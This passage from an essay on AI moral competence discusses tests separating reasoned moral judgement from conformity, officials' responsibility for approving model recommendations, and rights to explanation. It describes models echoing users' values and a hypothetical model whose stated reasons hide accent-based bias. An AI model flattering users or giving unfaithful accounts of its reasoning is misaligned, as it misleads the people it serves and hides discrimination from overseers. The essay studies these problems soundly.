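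Olson himself raises the further objection that the system would accept its basic principles only because its designers put them there, so the designers would have replaced Twitter as the authority. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society, though he takes the objection seriously and leaves it open. But abstract principles also leave more to interpretation. For example, many of the men who signed a declaration that all men are created equal owned slaves.

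With basic principles, the result therefore depends on luck in who the designers are rather than luck in the training data. This is still an improvement, because designers can publish ten principles and the public can dispute each one, while nobody can dispute every verdict that Delphi learned from.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Even a model with good principles may have learned only to produce answers its teachers approve of. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose ways to test for this. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where one of them teaches, the researchers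 regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A hospital would want that evidence before letting a model help allocate organs.

Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties for such tests, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also discusses:

- A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. It has probably read the familiar test questions along with commentary on the answers, so testers need new cases that make guessing hard. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a highly unusual family relationship.
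- Moral questions depend on many considerations at once. A lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should vary both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant kind changes the answer.
- Norms differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

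They also want testers to vary the question format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgements. A model whose verdict depends on such labels isn't responding only to moral reasons.

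Other researchers have tried parts of this programme. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, links them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it needs more information. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on existing test cases, but several did significantly worse than people on new cases that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Ready-made cases may overstate models' ability because their writers have already picked out what matters.

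Scoring is difficult when the judge is another language model whose moral sense nobody has established. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes structural conditions that don't rely on human answers. Such checks can reveal incompetence without a settled moral standard, but a model that consistently picks out the wrong features could still pass.

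Some scholars think current models can only reproduce moral talk. In IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning", because language models predict plausible continuations of text. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, says a system would need formal versions of ethical theories, codes and relevant laws to reason morally.

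The argument from prediction describes what training rewards, which doesn't determine how a network predicts a good answer. The network might copy similar text, or it might track who got hurt and who had consented, and researchers have to find out which. Bringsjord's condition would also rule out nearly everyone, since few people have formal versions of their own principles.

IBM Think also reports an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations with Claude. The model often repeated the values that users had expressed and strongly resisted them in only about 3% of conversations. This fits the view that models conform to whoever is talking but doesn't prove it, because a competent adviser would also usually agree with a user who says that honesty matters.

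To distinguish a response to reasons from conformity to a teacher, researchers have to separate the two. A model that the critic has corrected fifty times may have learned her reasons, or it may have learned to predict her. Both would give the same verdicts as long as she judges well. The association could change the facts and her stated opinion independently, using cases with clear answers:

| | The critic's stated opinion stays the same | The critic's stated opinion changes |
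|---|---|---|
| The relevant facts stay the same | Neither model should change its verdict | Only the conforming model should change |
| The relevant facts change | Only the model that responds to reasons should change | Both models should change |

For example, the critic says that the man has a good excuse, but the complaint then shows that his mother was well and he spent the evening at a party. A model that responds to reasons should now blame him, despite what the critic said. In another run, the critic says she blames the man whose mother was dying but gives no new reason, and the model should still excuse him.

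A more sophisticated conformist could pass by predicting what the critic would say if she knew all the facts. Her blind spots provide a harder test. Suppose she tends to judge people more harshly when their letters contain spelling mistakes. If the model does the same, it has learned her habits along with her reasons. If it disagrees with her only in those cases and gives a reason that she accepts on reflection, that is better evidence that it responds to reasons. But it could have learned the fairer habit from other people. The test also requires somebody to decide first that her harshness is a fault.

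None of these tests would establish competence in the strongest sense that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, thinks current systems aren't morally competent but future ones might be.

### Whether the person in the loop is responsible

If a verdict can lead to a formal warning or cost someone his home, somebody should answer for it. The model can't, and its developers may have had no way to foresee how it would treat a particular complaint. The usual remedy is to have an official approve each decision. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue that her approval isn't enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

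1. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she controls it and can know enough about what she is doing.
2. An official who can overrule the system has control.
3. If she disagrees with its recommendation and sees no explanation, she can't tell whether the system has noticed something she missed or has made a mistake.
4. Whatever she does next is partly a gamble. If it turns out badly, she can plead that she had no way of knowing.
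5. To be responsible, she therefore needs an explanation, and one that gives reasons suits her best because she can weigh it against her own.

Suppose the official thinks the man did nothing wrong, but the model recommends a warning because he has broken the same promise three times. She can check the file and change her mind. If the model's reason is instead that he should have left his mother for an hour, she can reject that reason.

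Step 4 excuses her too easily. She knows that she doesn't understand the recommendation, so she could set it aside and investigate. If she approves it anyway, she is responsible for taking the risk, much as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is responsible for hitting a car he couldn't see. But an explanation would also make her responsible for the judgement itself. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) makes the related point that an official whose only reason for a decision is that the AI recommended it acts as the system's instrument and doesn't exercise her own agency.

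The division of responsibility is less obvious when the model's stated reason is unfaithful. Suppose the man's accent again tips the model towards a warning, but the stated reason is that he could have phoned. The official confirms that he had a working phone, agrees that this matters and approves the warning. She can defend that decision without mentioning the model, so she seems responsible for it. But if the model recommends warnings for men with accents and lets others off for the same conduct, she may make a defensible decision every time and still take part in discrimination. She can't answer for a pattern she couldn't see from the explanations, but the association can, because it could have tested the model on pairs of complaints.

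She is less responsible if she lacks time, even when the reasons are faithful. If she has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. She can read that the man could have phoned, but she doesn't have time to call him and ask why he didn't. She has an explanation and the power to overrule the model, but she doesn't know enough to judge. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set her workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because the person takes the blame for a system over which they have little control.

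### Whether people are owed an explanation

The man who receives the warning also has an interest in an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them, based on their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules so that they can plan, and how it applied those rules to them so that they can challenge mistakes. If the man learns that he was warned because he could have phoned, he can show that his phone was broken or make sure to phone next time.

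This gives him a claim to a true explanation, not just a convincing one. If his accent caused the warning but he is told that his phone did, he may buy a new phone and still receive a second warning. He needs the association's rule, the facts it relied on and a way to dispute them.

Brand and Nannini start from duties instead of rights. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they argue that a moral claim binds two people only if both are subject to the same law. A loan applicant who demands that a bank judge her on merit has to accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if they changed places. Both must also be able to give and accept reasons. Brand and Nannini think a machine can't enter this relationship, because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do and doesn't share human vulnerability. When an employee relies on an opaque system, the exchange of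 reasons between her and the applicant breaks down. An explanation helps restore it, because the employee can consider the system's reasons and then adopt them as her own or reject them.

The requirement that both sides could change places is questionable, since people have duties to infants and animals who will never be in their position. Brand and Nannini set such cases aside because AI systems take over roles from fully rational adults, such as bank employees. Their account of the employee doesn't need the requirement, because she owes the applicant reasons as the person making the decision, regardless of what a machine can do.

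Neither argument shows that an explanation from a machine is valuable in itself. Vredenburgh values explanations for what people can do with them, and Brand and Nannini describe the moral value of explanation tools as instrumental. The difference between the two views is clearer when an explanation has no practical use. Suppose the association correctly turns down a man's application for a flat, he has no right of appeal, and he is about to emigrate. An explanation wouldn't help him plan or correct a mistake, but refusing him one would still seem disrespectful. Brand and Nannini's idea of reciprocity accounts for this better, because by giving him reasons the association treats him as someone it has to justify itself to. It can't do that with a letter that a model wrote and nobody at the association has read. Even if the letter listed every correct reason, he could fairly ask to speak to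 someone prepared to defend them.
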